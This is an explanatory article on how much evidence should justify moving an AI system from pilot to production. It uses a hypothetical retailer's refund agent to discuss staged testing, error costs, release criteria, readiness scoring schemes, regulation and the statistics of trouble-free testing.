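# What evidence should justify moving an AI system from pilot to production

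## Pilots, production and the decision between them

Organizations usually try an artificial intelligence (AI) system on a small scale before they depend on it. This trial is a *pilot*, a limited run on real or realistic work at a stage when the organization could drop the system and carry on as before. *Production* is regular use, in which real outcomes depend on the system. In the *go/no-go decision* between the two, the organization can move the system to production, decide against it, or postpone the choice and gather more evidence. *Manage*, part of the guidance on AI risk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls for determining both whether a system achieves its intended purpose and whether its deployment should proceed. A system can achieve its purpose and still be unsuitable for deployment, since AI may be the wrong solution to the business problem.

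An AI *model* is a program that has learned from data to turn an input into an output, such as a transaction into a fraud score or a question into a reply. An *agent* is a model plus the software that lets it work through a task in several steps, using tools such as databases, email or a payment system. An agent's *authority* is the set of actions it may take without a person's approval. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), uses the word more broadly, for every action that the agent's tools and permissions allow. The framework distinguishes authority from autonomy, the degree to which the agent chooses its own steps. An agent that follows a fixed script has little autonomy, but it can still move money if the script includes a bank transfer.

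A hypothetical retailer receives 2,000 refund requests a day. Staff look up each order and either pay or refuse, and they get 2% of these decisions wrong, or 40 a day. The retailer is considering an AI agent that could at first only suggest decisions for an employee to confirm, later pay small refunds itself, and eventually pay all refunds. Even if the software stayed the same, the damage it could do in an afternoon would grow at each stage.

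### What each stage of testing adds

Testing usually starts with cheap, safe methods and moves to more expensive, realistic ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical sequence for systems that control equipment or networks, and most of it also applies to the retailer.

The retailer first tests the agent on stored data, comparing its decisions on old requests with the recorded ones. This costs little and poses no risk to customers. Next, in shadow mode, which medicine calls a silent trial, the agent receives live requests, and the retailer records its decisions without using them. This shows how the agent handles current conditions, such as this week's customers and their half-completed forms. In limited live use, the agent handles a small share of requests, and only then can the retailer see what its decisions cause, such as complaints or a change of tactics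 among fraudsters. Full release covers more requests over a longer period, which brings in rare cases that a small trial will probably miss.

Medical researchers grade evidence in much the same way. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Adult Cardiovascular Medicine and Surgery* distinguishes between studies on historical data, silent deployments, and systems that clinicians use in care. According to *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), tests on historical data are not enough because they cannot fully predict how a system behaves in live use.

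Sometimes the stored data does not contain the outcome of interest. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) describes a development team that wanted to know whether pupils answered the next question correctly after help from an AI tutor. A test on single stored exchanges cannot measure that, because it depends on what the pupil does next. The team now uses stored data only to check that a change is fit to show to pupils, then runs a live experiment for one or two weeks.

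Early results can also raise expectations that live use does not meet. *PEAR* (2026), by an e-commerce search team, tracks two changes to a product-search system through successive tests. In shadow mode, a scoring model estimated that the changes would raise orders by 46% and 62%. A short live test showed gains of 15% and 30%. A longer test on more users, which measured orders per daily user, showed gains of 2.7% and 2.2%. Because the measures and conditions differed between stages, the team compares only the direction of the effects, which was positive at every stage. But the change that scored higher in shadow mode finished with the smaller gain, and a budget based on the 62% estimate would have been far too optimistic. Elsewhere in the same project, six candidates passed the shadow stage during two rounds of search, but neither round ended in a significant gain in the long live test.

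In live use, results also depend on the people who use the system. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* reviews 54 randomized trials, 74.1% of which pointed towards a benefit. In one of the others, the AI found many more potentially missing diagnoses than standard practice did. But clinicians accepted few of its alerts, which testing the model's accuracy alone would not have revealed, and the quality of care did not measurably improve.

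### Correct answers, errors and uncertainty

All of these tests need something to check the output against, ideally *ground truth*, which is the correct answer or the real outcome. Ground truth is often hard to get. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out that decision-makers do not normally know the right decision in each case; if they did, they would not need an algorithm to approximate it. The retailer's files show what staff decided, and staff are wrong 2% of the time. An agent that matched the files perfectly would reproduce 40 mistakes a day, and a more accurate agent would score lower. To get closer to the truth, the retailer would have to inspect returned goods or have experienced staff re-examine a sample of cases.

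Agents add a further difficulty because the same request can produce different replies on different runs, several of them acceptable (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026). A tester therefore cannot simply compare the reply with one expected answer.

Mistakes come in two kinds. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* defines a "positive" decision as one that benefits the customer. Under that definition, a *false positive* is a refund paid to someone who did not deserve it, and a *false negative* is a refusal to someone who did. (In a medical test, "positive" usually means that the disease is present, so the definition is worth checking each time.) A single error rate does not show how many mistakes are of each kind. An agent could make 40 mistakes a day, the same number as the staff, but do the retailer far more harm because all 40 were refusals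 of honest customers.

Many models produce a score, and the organization chooses the cut-off above which it acts. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the quality of the scores independently of any cut-off. It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen true case higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Given one deserving and one undeserving refund request, a model with an AUROC of 0.9 would score the deserving one higher nine times in ten. AUROC does not measure how many honest customers the retailer will turn away at a particular cut-off.

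It also doesn't show whether the retailer's business will be better off. Google's *Measuring success*, a guide for machine-learning projects, describes a hypothetical model that predicts with 95% quality which customers are about to leave. The company uses it on a small sample of users, and more of them leave than before. One possible explanation is that the predictions arrive only a week ahead, too late for an offer to change anyone's mind.

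Any figure from a pilot also carries sampling error. A *confidence interval* is a range around an estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. If an agent gets 80 of 100 test cases right, the interval runs from roughly 71% to 87%. The tutoring developers used test sets of about a hundred examples, and once scores had passed 80%, the intervals were too wide to show whether a further change had helped. *PEAR* bases its decisions on such intervals. A candidate moves up a stage if the whole interval for its effect is above zero and stops if the whole interval is below zero. If the interval includes zero, testing continues.

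Even a precise estimate becomes less reliable over time because of *drift*, a change in the inputs or in how they relate to the correct outputs. The retailer might start selling furniture and receive new kinds of request, or shorten its return period, so that a request that should have been paid in May should be refused in June.

### Releasing a bad system, withholding a good one

In a go/no-go decision, an organization can mistakenly release a system that does harm or withhold one that would have helped. The first error tends to be visible, with a date and identifiable victims. After the second, the retailer continues to make its usual 40 mistakes a day, and nobody counts them as a consequence of the decision.

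Stricter testing reduces the risk of approving a bad system but raises the risk of rejecting a good one. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates how large the second risk can become, using a hypothetical pool of 1,000 unacceptable models and 10 good ones. Each test passes a bad model 30% of the time and fails a good one 5% of the time, and a model must pass every test. The target is for a model that passes them all to have a 99% probability of being good. If the tests err independently, eight are enough, and 66% of the good models pass. But similar tests tend to miss the same flaws. At a correlation of 0.5 between the underlying test scores, the same target takes 5,182 tests, and fewer than one in ten good models pass. These figures come from a mathematical model, not real release processes, and few organizations have a thousand bad candidates to screen. But whenever a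 system must pass every check, each added check is another chance to reject a good one.

### Weighing the two errors

How much evidence is enough depends on what each error costs. Let *q* be the probability, on the evidence so far, that the retailer's agent is better than its staff. Let *G* be the gain from releasing the agent if it is better, and *L* the loss from releasing it if it is worse. Release then has an expected value of *qG* − (1 − *q*)*L*. Keeping the present arrangement has a value of zero, so release is worthwhile when

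*q* > *L* / (*L* + *G*).

Suppose a good agent would cut daily mistakes from 40 to 20, a bad one would raise them to 80, and each mistake costs $50. Over 90 days, the good agent saves $90,000. The bad one costs $180,000 if it runs for the whole period, but only $10,000 if the retailer notices and switches back after five days. Suppose also that a bad agent with authority over all refunds could pay fraudsters $900,000 before anyone stopped it, and that the retailer could not recover the money.

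| Situation | Loss if the agent is bad | Gain if it is good | Probability of "good" needed for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault runs for 90 days | $180,000 | $90,000 | 67% |
| Retailer switches back after 5 days | $10,000 | $90,000 | 10% |
| Large, unrecoverable payout | $900,000 | $90,000 | 91% |

The 10% would be reckless if the retailer could not detect the fault within five days. Being able to reverse a deployment easily lowers the evidence required only if somebody is monitoring the system and the old process still works. IMDA likewise lists tolerance for error and the reversibility of an agent's actions among the factors that determine risk. One of its case studies is Dayos, an automation company whose agent handles password resets without an engineer but is not allowed to make security changes.

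The same arithmetic applies to single cases. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a paper on allocating donated kidneys, sets the cost of a false positive at 1 and that of a false negative at β, and derives a probability cut-off of 1/(1 + β). If refusing an honest customer costs the retailer four times as much as paying an undeserved refund, it should pay whenever the customer is at least 20% likely to be honest. Whether people or software do better can also depend on relative costs. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compared judges with a pretrial risk score used alone, and found the judges preferable when a false positive cost at least about as much as a false negative.

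Conventional statistical tests do not account for these losses. Manski (2026) objects in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* that medical trials routinely accept a 5% chance of adopting an inferior new treatment and a 10–20% chance of missing a superior one, regardless of how much the patient stands to lose. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) retells a hypothetical example of Manski's in which patients with a terminal cancer live one year on the standard treatment and would live either four months or five years on a new one. The usual error rates are stricter for the mistake that does less harm. Wrongly adopting the new treatment has an expected loss of 0.05 × 2/3 of a year, about 12 days, while wrongly rejecting it has an expected loss of 0.20 × 4 years, nearly ten months.

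Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, applied this reasoning to US drug approval, where the standard threshold allows a 2.5% chance of approving an ineffective drug. The threshold that minimized expected loss was 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which they treated as a terminal illness with no existing therapies, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. An AI system that can do grave harm therefore needs stronger evidence, but one that could relieve a grave existing harm can justify release on less.

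The simple formula omits the value of waiting. *A comprehensive algorithm for approval of health technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) shows that holding back can be right even when a technology looks worthwhile on current evidence, if approval commits unrecoverable money and better evidence is on its way. A refusal leaves the option of approving later. Approval may also prevent further research, since a randomized trial is hard to run once everyone has access to the treatment. *Expected value of information and decision making in HTA* (Eckermann and Willan, 2007) compares adopting at once, adopting while running a trial, and delaying while running a trial. It finds that evidence gathered after adoption is worth less when reversing the decision is expensive. For the retailer, most of the cost of reversal would be replacing staff. It can go back in a day while the refund team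 is still in place, but would need months of hiring and training after dismissing the team, so it should have stronger evidence for release before letting them go.

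## Setting release criteria before the pilot starts

Release criteria are measurable conditions, set before the pilot, that a system must meet for an organization to release it. The retailer writes down which results would lead it to release the refund agent, which would lead it to drop the agent, and which would leave the decision open.

### Writing the criteria

The retailer starts with the outcome it wants to change, which should be an effect on customers or money. *Transforming Location Retrieval at Airbnb* (2024) describes tests of new ways to choose the map area that a search covers. The main condition for full release is a statistically significant rise, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce, in the number of guests who book a home and do not cancel during the experiment. Airbnb's engineers measure this in an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to the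 old or new version. If they counted every booking, a search that pushed people into bookings they soon regretted would look successful. For the refund agent, the outcome is the share of wrong decisions, as judged by experienced reviewers who don't know whether the agent or an employee made them.

The retailer then measures its present process in the same way to get a baseline. Complaints alone would undercount staff mistakes, since nobody complains about an undeserved refund. The reviewers should also check staff decisions from the same weeks as the agent's, because returned Christmas presents make January hard to compare with May. Microsoft's *ML model production checklist* recommends a second, cruder comparison with the simplest alternative, such as always giving the most common answer. If 97% of refund requests deserve payment, a rule that pays everyone is wrong only 3% of the time, so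 an agent that is wrong 2.5% of the time is barely better than that rule.

The agent must also prevent enough mistakes to cover its cost. Suppose that running and supervising it costs $250 a day, which was left out of the earlier figures. At $50 a mistake, it must prevent five mistakes a day to break even. With 2,000 requests a day, that means reducing the error rate by 0.25 percentage points. The retailer therefore requires the whole 95% confidence interval for the reduction to lie above 0.25 points. An agent that halved the error rate in a small pilot would still fail if the interval ran from 0.1 to 1.9 points.

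An organization that would accept slightly worse results from a cheaper or faster system sets a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss it will tolerate, and requires evidence that the true loss is smaller. If the agent freed $1,000 of staff time a day, 20 extra mistakes would cancel the saving, so the retailer might set the margin at ten, or 0.5 points. An interval from 0.2 points better to 0.4 points worse would pass. An interval from 0.6 points better to 0.8 points worse would fail, even though the difference is not statistically significant, because the true loss could plausibly exceed the margin. Almost any comparison will show "no significant difference" if the sample is small enough, so that result does not prove that two processes are equally good, though people often read it that way.

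Booking.com has used non-inferiority tests on systems already in production. *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality* (Castelli, Chouliaras and Goldenberg, 2025) describes A/B tests that compared systems nobody was retraining regularly with simple, cheap baselines. In most cases the baseline was non-inferior. The systems had beaten such baselines when they were new, so they had evidently degraded.

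A *guardrail metric* is a measure that must not get worse, whatever else improves. It covers harm that the main outcome leaves out. On stored data, for instance, Airbnb's engineers can include more of the homes that people went on to book by drawing a larger search area, but the area becomes less relevant. Speed is another common guardrail. *150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) reports that Booking.com slowed its responses by about 30% in an experiment, which reduced conversion, the rate at which visitors book, by about 0.5%.

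Guardrails need margins too, since no finite sample can prove that a measure has not worsened at all. The retailer decides that wrongful refusals may rise by at most 0.2 percentage points, or four more honest customers refused per day. It also keeps its list of guardrails short because each one adds a chance of rejecting a good agent.

The retailer next sets the number of requests and the end date. If the agent's true mistake rate is 1%, compared with 2% for staff, testing each on about 4,200 requests gives the agent roughly an 80% chance of meeting the 0.25-point condition. Fixing the end in advance also keeps the retailer from checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they happen to look good. Comparing two identical processes at ten points during a trial, and stopping at the first significant difference, raises the chance of a false finding from 5% to about 19%.

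Finally, the criteria name the person who decides whether to release the system. At Booking.com, Castelli and colleagues found teams that did not know they owned a system, and systems that had passed automatically to a senior manager with no technical background. Three teams shared responsibility for a model that recommended departure airports. When one of its data sources failed, the model began to recommend just the most popular airport. The retailer gives the decision to its head of customer service, who will have to handle the complaints, rather than to the project leader, whose budget may depend on release.

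### Why the criteria cannot wait for the results

Suppose instead that the retailer runs the pilot first, then looks for signs of success among 20 measures, including reply times, complaints and repeat purchases. An agent that has no effect has, say, a 5% chance of looking better on each measure by luck. If the measures vary independently, the chance that at least one looks better is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Someone can then argue that this measure was the one that mattered.

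Suppose the retailer initially thinks a better agent and a useless one are equally likely. If 80% of better agents and 5% of useless ones would meet a fixed criterion, a pass raises the probability of a better agent to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05), or 94%. If the retailer instead searches 20 measures after the pilot for one the agent passes, nearly every better agent passes, but so do 64% of useless ones, and a pass raises the probability only to 1 / (1 + 0.64), or 61%. With enough measures, thresholds and customer groups to choose from, every agent passes and the retailer learns nothing from the pilot. An opponent of the project could find a failure in the same way.

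Unexpected findings can still be useful. If customers served by the agent turn out to phone less often, the retailer can make that a criterion and test it on new requests.

### Accuracy thresholds and live results

Booking.com's experience is a well-known warning against relying on the easiest criterion to write, an accuracy threshold on stored data such as "95% correct on last year's requests". Bernardi and colleagues drew on about 150 models in use at the company, but compared stored-data and live results for only some of them. Each comparison tested a successful existing model against a proposed replacement, first on stored data and then in a live randomized trial that measured a business result such as conversion.

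Data Science Central's *Surprise*, which summarizes the study, reports a correlation of −0.1 between gains on stored data and business gains across 23 classifiers and rankers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose in strict proportion, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relationship. With 23 comparisons, the 90% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.44 to 0.26, which rules out a strong positive link but not a weak one.

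Bernardi and colleagues suggest several reasons. A product that has improved for years may have little business value left to gain. As models get better, the old and new versions also disagree about fewer users, so an experiment has fewer cases in which to detect a difference. Developers also often train a model on a substitute for the real goal. One model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a visitor was viewing. Visitors clicked to compare them, had too many near-identical choices, and booked less.

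Accurate predictions can also unsettle people. PhocusWire, a travel-industry news outlet, describes a Booking.com experiment in which the site showed business travelers the room it expected them to pick. The model was right 75% of the time, but users hated the feature. The result was clear within a day.

Amazon's results are more encouraging. *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared 114 pairs of ranking models by showing shoppers lists that merged both models' results and counting the units they bought. The best stored-data measures, which used records of actual purchases, matched the live result in 94% of all pairs and in 97% of the 101 pairs with a statistically significant live difference. With estimated purchase probabilities instead of those records, agreement on the same 101 pairs fell to between 66%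 and 78%.

The two studies are compatible because Wang and colleagues asked only which model would win, while the Booking.com correlation also depends on the size of the gain. Amazon's best measures were also very close to the business result, since both counted purchases. An organization therefore has to check whether stored-data scores predict business results for its own system. Breck, Cai and colleagues (2017), in *The ML Test Score*, suggest a small live experiment with a deliberately worsened model, to see whether the business result falls along with the stored-data score. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, used one model to serve several test groups at the online retailer OTTO, each with different stored-data scores. They found scores that tracked clicks, purchases after a click, and units sold.

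Accuracy on reviewed old requests is a sensible condition for starting the refund agent's pilot. An agent that gets one in five wrong shouldn't handle customers' requests. But the release decision should not be based on a rise from 98% to 99%, because it needs outcomes from live use.

### Published readiness schemes

Several companies have published general lists of what a system needs before release. The oldest of the four compared here, Google's ML Test Score (Breck et al., 2017), gives a team half a point for each test it runs by hand and documents, and a full point if the test runs automatically and repeatedly. The score measures how thoroughly a team tests, and only indirectly how good the system is. Microsoft's list has no score, and its questions include whether the team can obtain ground truth in production and whether it has set hard limits on performance, speed and cost. A team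 that cannot satisfy every item may still go ahead after considering them all.

Booking.com's assessment requires more evidence from live use. Its full standard includes an A/B test that the team repeats after six months, and the ability to disable the system or return to an earlier version. The requirements are stricter for systems that are more important to the business. A system counts as critical if, for example, it brings in more than 1% of yearly revenue.

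*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes the ProofAgent Index, which rates four things from 0 to 100: the agent's behavior under test, the quality of its instructions and tools, its compliance with applicable rules, and its governance, which includes ownership, monitoring and the ability to reverse a release.

| Scheme | Requirements | How it reaches a result | Evidence that it predicts success in use |
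|---|---|---|---|
| Breck and colleagues | 28 tests of data, model, infrastructure and monitoring | Lowest of four section totals | Interviews with 36 Google teams; no figures on later performance |
| Microsoft | 11 questions | Team's judgment | None |
| Castelli and colleagues | 25 quality attributes | Score out of 100, plus a maturity level that depends on specific requirements | High scores went with lasting business impact; no figures |
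| Bousetouane | Four ratings | Combined score, with a cap after a serious failure | Tests of 12 agent configurations; none in live use |

The evidence in the last column is limited. Breck and colleagues show that teams found problems by using their questions. One team found a thousand-line file of code with no tests, and another realized it had no way to notice poor predictions confined to one country. The list is therefore useful to engineers, but this does not show that a system scoring four will do better in use than one scoring two. Booking.com includes a successful A/B test in its score, which guarantees some association with business impact. For agents, Huo and colleagues find no widely accepted standard for how much testing is enough, and developers choose failure thresholds project by project.

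### Averages and hard blocks

A combined score can hide an unacceptable failure in one group. Suppose 100 of the retailer's 2,000 daily requests are in Spanish. Staff make 38 mistakes on the English requests and two on the Spanish ones, while the agent makes 11 on the English requests and ten on the Spanish ones. Total mistakes fall from 40 to 21, but Spanish-speaking customers face five times as many as before. Breck and colleagues give a similar example, in which overall accuracy rises by 1% while accuracy in one country drops by 50%. They suggest a separate limit for each important group, such as an error rate below 5%.

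Their own score is less strict. Taking the lowest of the four section totals prevents good monitoring from making up for bad data, but points within a section add up. A team could skip one test in every section, including the one for important groups, and still score six, which is in the top band. Booking.com's formula has the same weakness. A system that completely misses one of the 25 requirements, such as fairness, still scores 96 out of 100. Castelli and colleagues deal with this through the maturity level, which a system cannot reach without meeting particular requirements, however high its score.

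A *hard block* is a condition that prevents release regardless of the other results. Bousetouane argues for combining such blocks with a geometric mean, which for four ratings is the fourth root of their product and falls further than an ordinary average when one rating is low. One agent in the tests, a weak model in a healthcare setting, scored 52 for behavior and 92, 92 and 93 on the other ratings. Its geometric mean was 80, only two points below its ordinary average, despite the poor behavior rating. No hard block applied, and the agent was classed as "ready with caveats". It then failed a test on new cases. A finance agent that scored 96 for behavior, with weaker ratings elsewhere, also had a geometric mean of 80 and passed.

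This is a good argument for a minimum rating on behavior, but the index had none that caught this agent. Six of the 12 configurations triggered one of the index's blocks, which cap the score at 64, but all six were already below 57, so the blocks changed no scores. The behavior rating alone would have separated the four agents that passed, which rated 96 or more, from the eight that failed, which rated 52 or less. These published ratings imply an AUROC of 1 for behavior, but Bousetouane reports 0.80. A minimum of 90 set now would be chosen after seeing the results, so it would need a test on other agents. The tests were also small, with 25 exchanges to calculate each score and ten to check it, and Bousetouane is affiliated with the company that develops the index.

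Hard blocks can also be too strict. If the retailer blocked release after a single mistake on a Spanish request, it would reject almost any agent, including one as good as its staff. In a pilot with about 210 such requests, a limit of ten mistakes works much better. It would stop an agent with a 10% error rate more than 99 times in 100, and one with a 2% error rate less than once in 100. A limit of zero makes sense for failures the retailer would not accept even once, such as showing one customer another's address, although a pilot with no such failures does not prove that one will never happen.

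### Official rules

The US and EU rules require or recommend a decision process but let the organization set the numerical thresholds. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework places an initial go/no-go decision after the organization has mapped the system's context and likely effects. Another decision, under the framework's *Manage* function, follows once the organization has measured the risks. NIST does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable.

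Article 60 of the EU AI Act, which is binding, allows providers to test certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions before putting them on the market. Providers need a testing plan, approval from the national authority and, in most cases, the informed consent of the people involved. The system's decisions must be reversible or able to be disregarded, and a test may last six months, extendable once by six more. An amendment postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). An ordinary refund agent would probably fall outside the high-risk category.

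### A criteria sheet for the refund agent

The retailer's sheet fits on one page. If staff made 84 mistakes in their 4,200 requests, the agent would meet the main condition by making 50 or fewer.

| Item | What the retailer commits to |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the agent may decide refund requests without an employee's approval, under a daily limit on total payouts |
| Outcome | Share of wrong decisions, according to reviewers who do not know who made them |
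| Baseline | Staff decisions on randomly assigned requests in the same weeks; about 2% wrong |
| Minimum improvement | Whole 95% confidence interval for the reduction in mistakes above 0.25 percentage points |
| Guardrail: wrongful refusals | Upper end of the 95% interval no more than 0.2 points above the staff rate |
| Guardrail: speed | At least 95% of customers receive a decision within a day |
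| Hard blocks | Any disclosure of another customer's data; any payment beyond the daily limit; more than ten mistakes in about 210 Spanish requests |
| Sample and dates | 100 requests a day each for agent and staff, March 1 to April 11; 4,200 each |
| Who decides | Head of customer service, by April 18 |
| Release | The agent meets every condition |
| Stop | A hard block applies, or the whole interval shows more mistakes than staff make |
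| Gather more evidence | Any other result; one further pilot on new requests, with the same criteria |

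## How many trouble-free cases are enough

Under the retailer's criteria sheet, a single disclosure of another customer's data blocks release. Suppose the pilot ends after 4,200 requests with no disclosure. The observed rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. An agent that discloses data once in 5,000 requests on average would complete a pilot of this size without a disclosure 43% of the time.

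Let *p* be the probability that the agent fails on any one request. "Failure" here means a specific serious event, such as a disclosure, and not every wrong decision. If *p* stays the same and requests are independent, meaning that one result does not affect the chance of another, the probability of *n* requests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The retailer can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The number of clean cases it needs follows from

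(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Time at 2,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Less than a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | A day and a half |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5 months |
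| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4 years |

The pilot's 4,200 requests without a data disclosure rule out only disclosure rates above about 1 in 1,400. At 2,000 requests a day, the agent could still disclose someone's data more than once a day.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako et al., 2020) distinguishes 95% confidence from a 95% probability that the system is good enough, which also depends on how likely the system was to be good before the test. If only 10 of 1,000 candidate agents never disclose data and the other 990 do so on average once in 1,000 requests, about 50 of the bad agents will get through a 3,000-request test without a disclosure, along with the 10 good ones.

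### When a failure occurs

If the agent fails once, the retailer has to ask which values of *p* would make a record with at most one failure unlikely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 4.74/*p*.

With one failure, the retailer needs about 4,740 cases instead of 3,000 to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. It needs about 6,300 cases with two failures and 7,750 with three. If it stops at 3,000 cases with one failure, it can rule out only rates above about 1 in 630.

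These figures hold only if the retailer fixes the number of cases in advance, as its criteria sheet does. If it plans 3,000 cases but continues to 4,740 after one failure, an agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a nearly 8% chance of passing instead of 5%. Sequential tests correct for this. The retailer would probably also repair the agent after a disclosure, and would then need a reason to count the earlier cases as evidence about the repaired version.

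### Predicting the next stretch

The retailer may care less about the rate than about whether a disclosure will happen next month. To calculate that, it needs a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible values of *p* before it sees any results. A simple choice is the uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The probability that the next *m* cases are all clean, after *n* clean ones, is then the average chance of *n* + *m* clean cases divided by the average chance of *n*:

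∫(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ d*p* / ∫(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

After 3,000 clean requests, the chance that the next 3,000 will also be clean is almost exactly one half. The chance of 30,000 more clean requests, or 15 days' worth, is about 1 in 11. The retailer has a 90% chance of no failure over only about the next 330 requests, a sixth of a day. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) derive the same pattern for software that runs continuously in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. After a trouble-free period *t*₀, the chance of a further trouble-free period *t* is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

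Even odds are consistent with 95% confidence in a rate below 1 in 1,000, because a rate somewhat below 1 in 1,000 can easily produce a failure in 3,000 cases. The uniform prior is also pessimistic. It gives the agent a 50% chance of failing on its first request and only a 0.1% chance of having a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. A retailer that has already tested the agent on stored requests knows more about it than this prior assumes.

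### Why testing cannot establish extreme reliability

Littlewood and Strigini wrote about software in aircraft, trains and power stations. A common requirement in civil aviation was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. That is reasonable, because even that rate leaves roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But without favorable prior evidence, software must run for a billion hours in testing without failure to have a 50% chance of running for another billion without failure. With 1,000 copies running day and night, the testing would take 114 years.

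A more favorable prior can make the result look better, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini consider an assessor who sees 1,000 hours without a failure and concludes that the software has an even chance of lasting a million hours. Under one prior that leads to this conclusion, the chance was already 46% before the test, so the 1,000 hours added four percentage points.

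They also find limits in other kinds of evidence. Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In one command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. A good development method adds only modest confidence. If it has succeeded in all eight earlier projects, the prediction formula gives it a 90% chance of succeeding in the ninth. Running several separately written programs side by side gives less protection than it seems to, since they tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A mathematical proof can show that software matches its specification, but the specification may be wrong about the world.

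In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at the debate, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say they never proposed a fixed limit on what testing can establish. Readers have often credited them with one, such as 1 failure in 10,000 uses, but the limit depends on the system, the other evidence and the budget. The retailer can rule out 1 disclosure in 10,000 requests within 15 days, but it cannot realistically wait four years to rule out 1 in a million.

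### Adding what is known beforehand

Testing alone is often too slow, so it makes sense to also use other evidence, such as code reviews, tests on stored cases and experience with similar systems. This evidence is hard to turn into a prior, which needs a probability for every possible failure rate. A manager may be able to defend the statement "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000", but probably not a full set of probabilities. Using a convenient curve to fill the gaps adds assumptions nobody has justified, and these can determine the answer when there are few or no failures.

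*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced *conservative Bayesian inference*, which requires only the limited statement. The method uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least favorable conclusion.

Suppose the retailer is 90% sure that the agent's rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and wants 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 1,000. In the worst case, a good agent has a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, the highest that the retailer's belief allows. A bad agent has a rate only just above 1 in 1,000. This makes the two as similar as possible, so a clean record does the least to tell them apart. If θ is the prior confidence, ε the lower rate and *p* the higher one, confidence after *n* clean cases is

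θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

Setting this to 0.95 gives *n* ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (*p* − ε).

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean cases needed for 95% confidence in a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,700 |
| 50% | 3,300 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. The research organization RAND calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Driving continuously at 25 miles an hour, 100 cars would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, according to Strigini (2021). An assessor who was already 90% sure that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles, while one who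 was 10% sure would need 476 million.

The reduction in the number of cases required is only as reliable as the prior. As the last row of the table shows, an overconfident manager could skip the test altogether. Careful development does not always justify such confidence. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) reports that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

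A small remaining doubt can matter more than the main estimate. Strigini (2025) gives the example of someone who is 90% sure that a system fails once in ten million uses but sees a 10% chance that it fails once in 100. The average failure probability is then about 1 in 1,000, and almost all of it comes from the 10% chance. Safe operation helps because it quickly makes a rate of 1 in 100 implausible.

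A single failure can also greatly increase the number of cases the method requires. Suppose the retailer with 90% prior confidence also assumes that every agent of this type has a failure rate of at least one in a million requests. One disclosure then raises the total number of cases it needs from 830 to about 7,700. In the worst case, a good agent almost never discloses data, so even one disclosure is strong evidence that the agent is bad.

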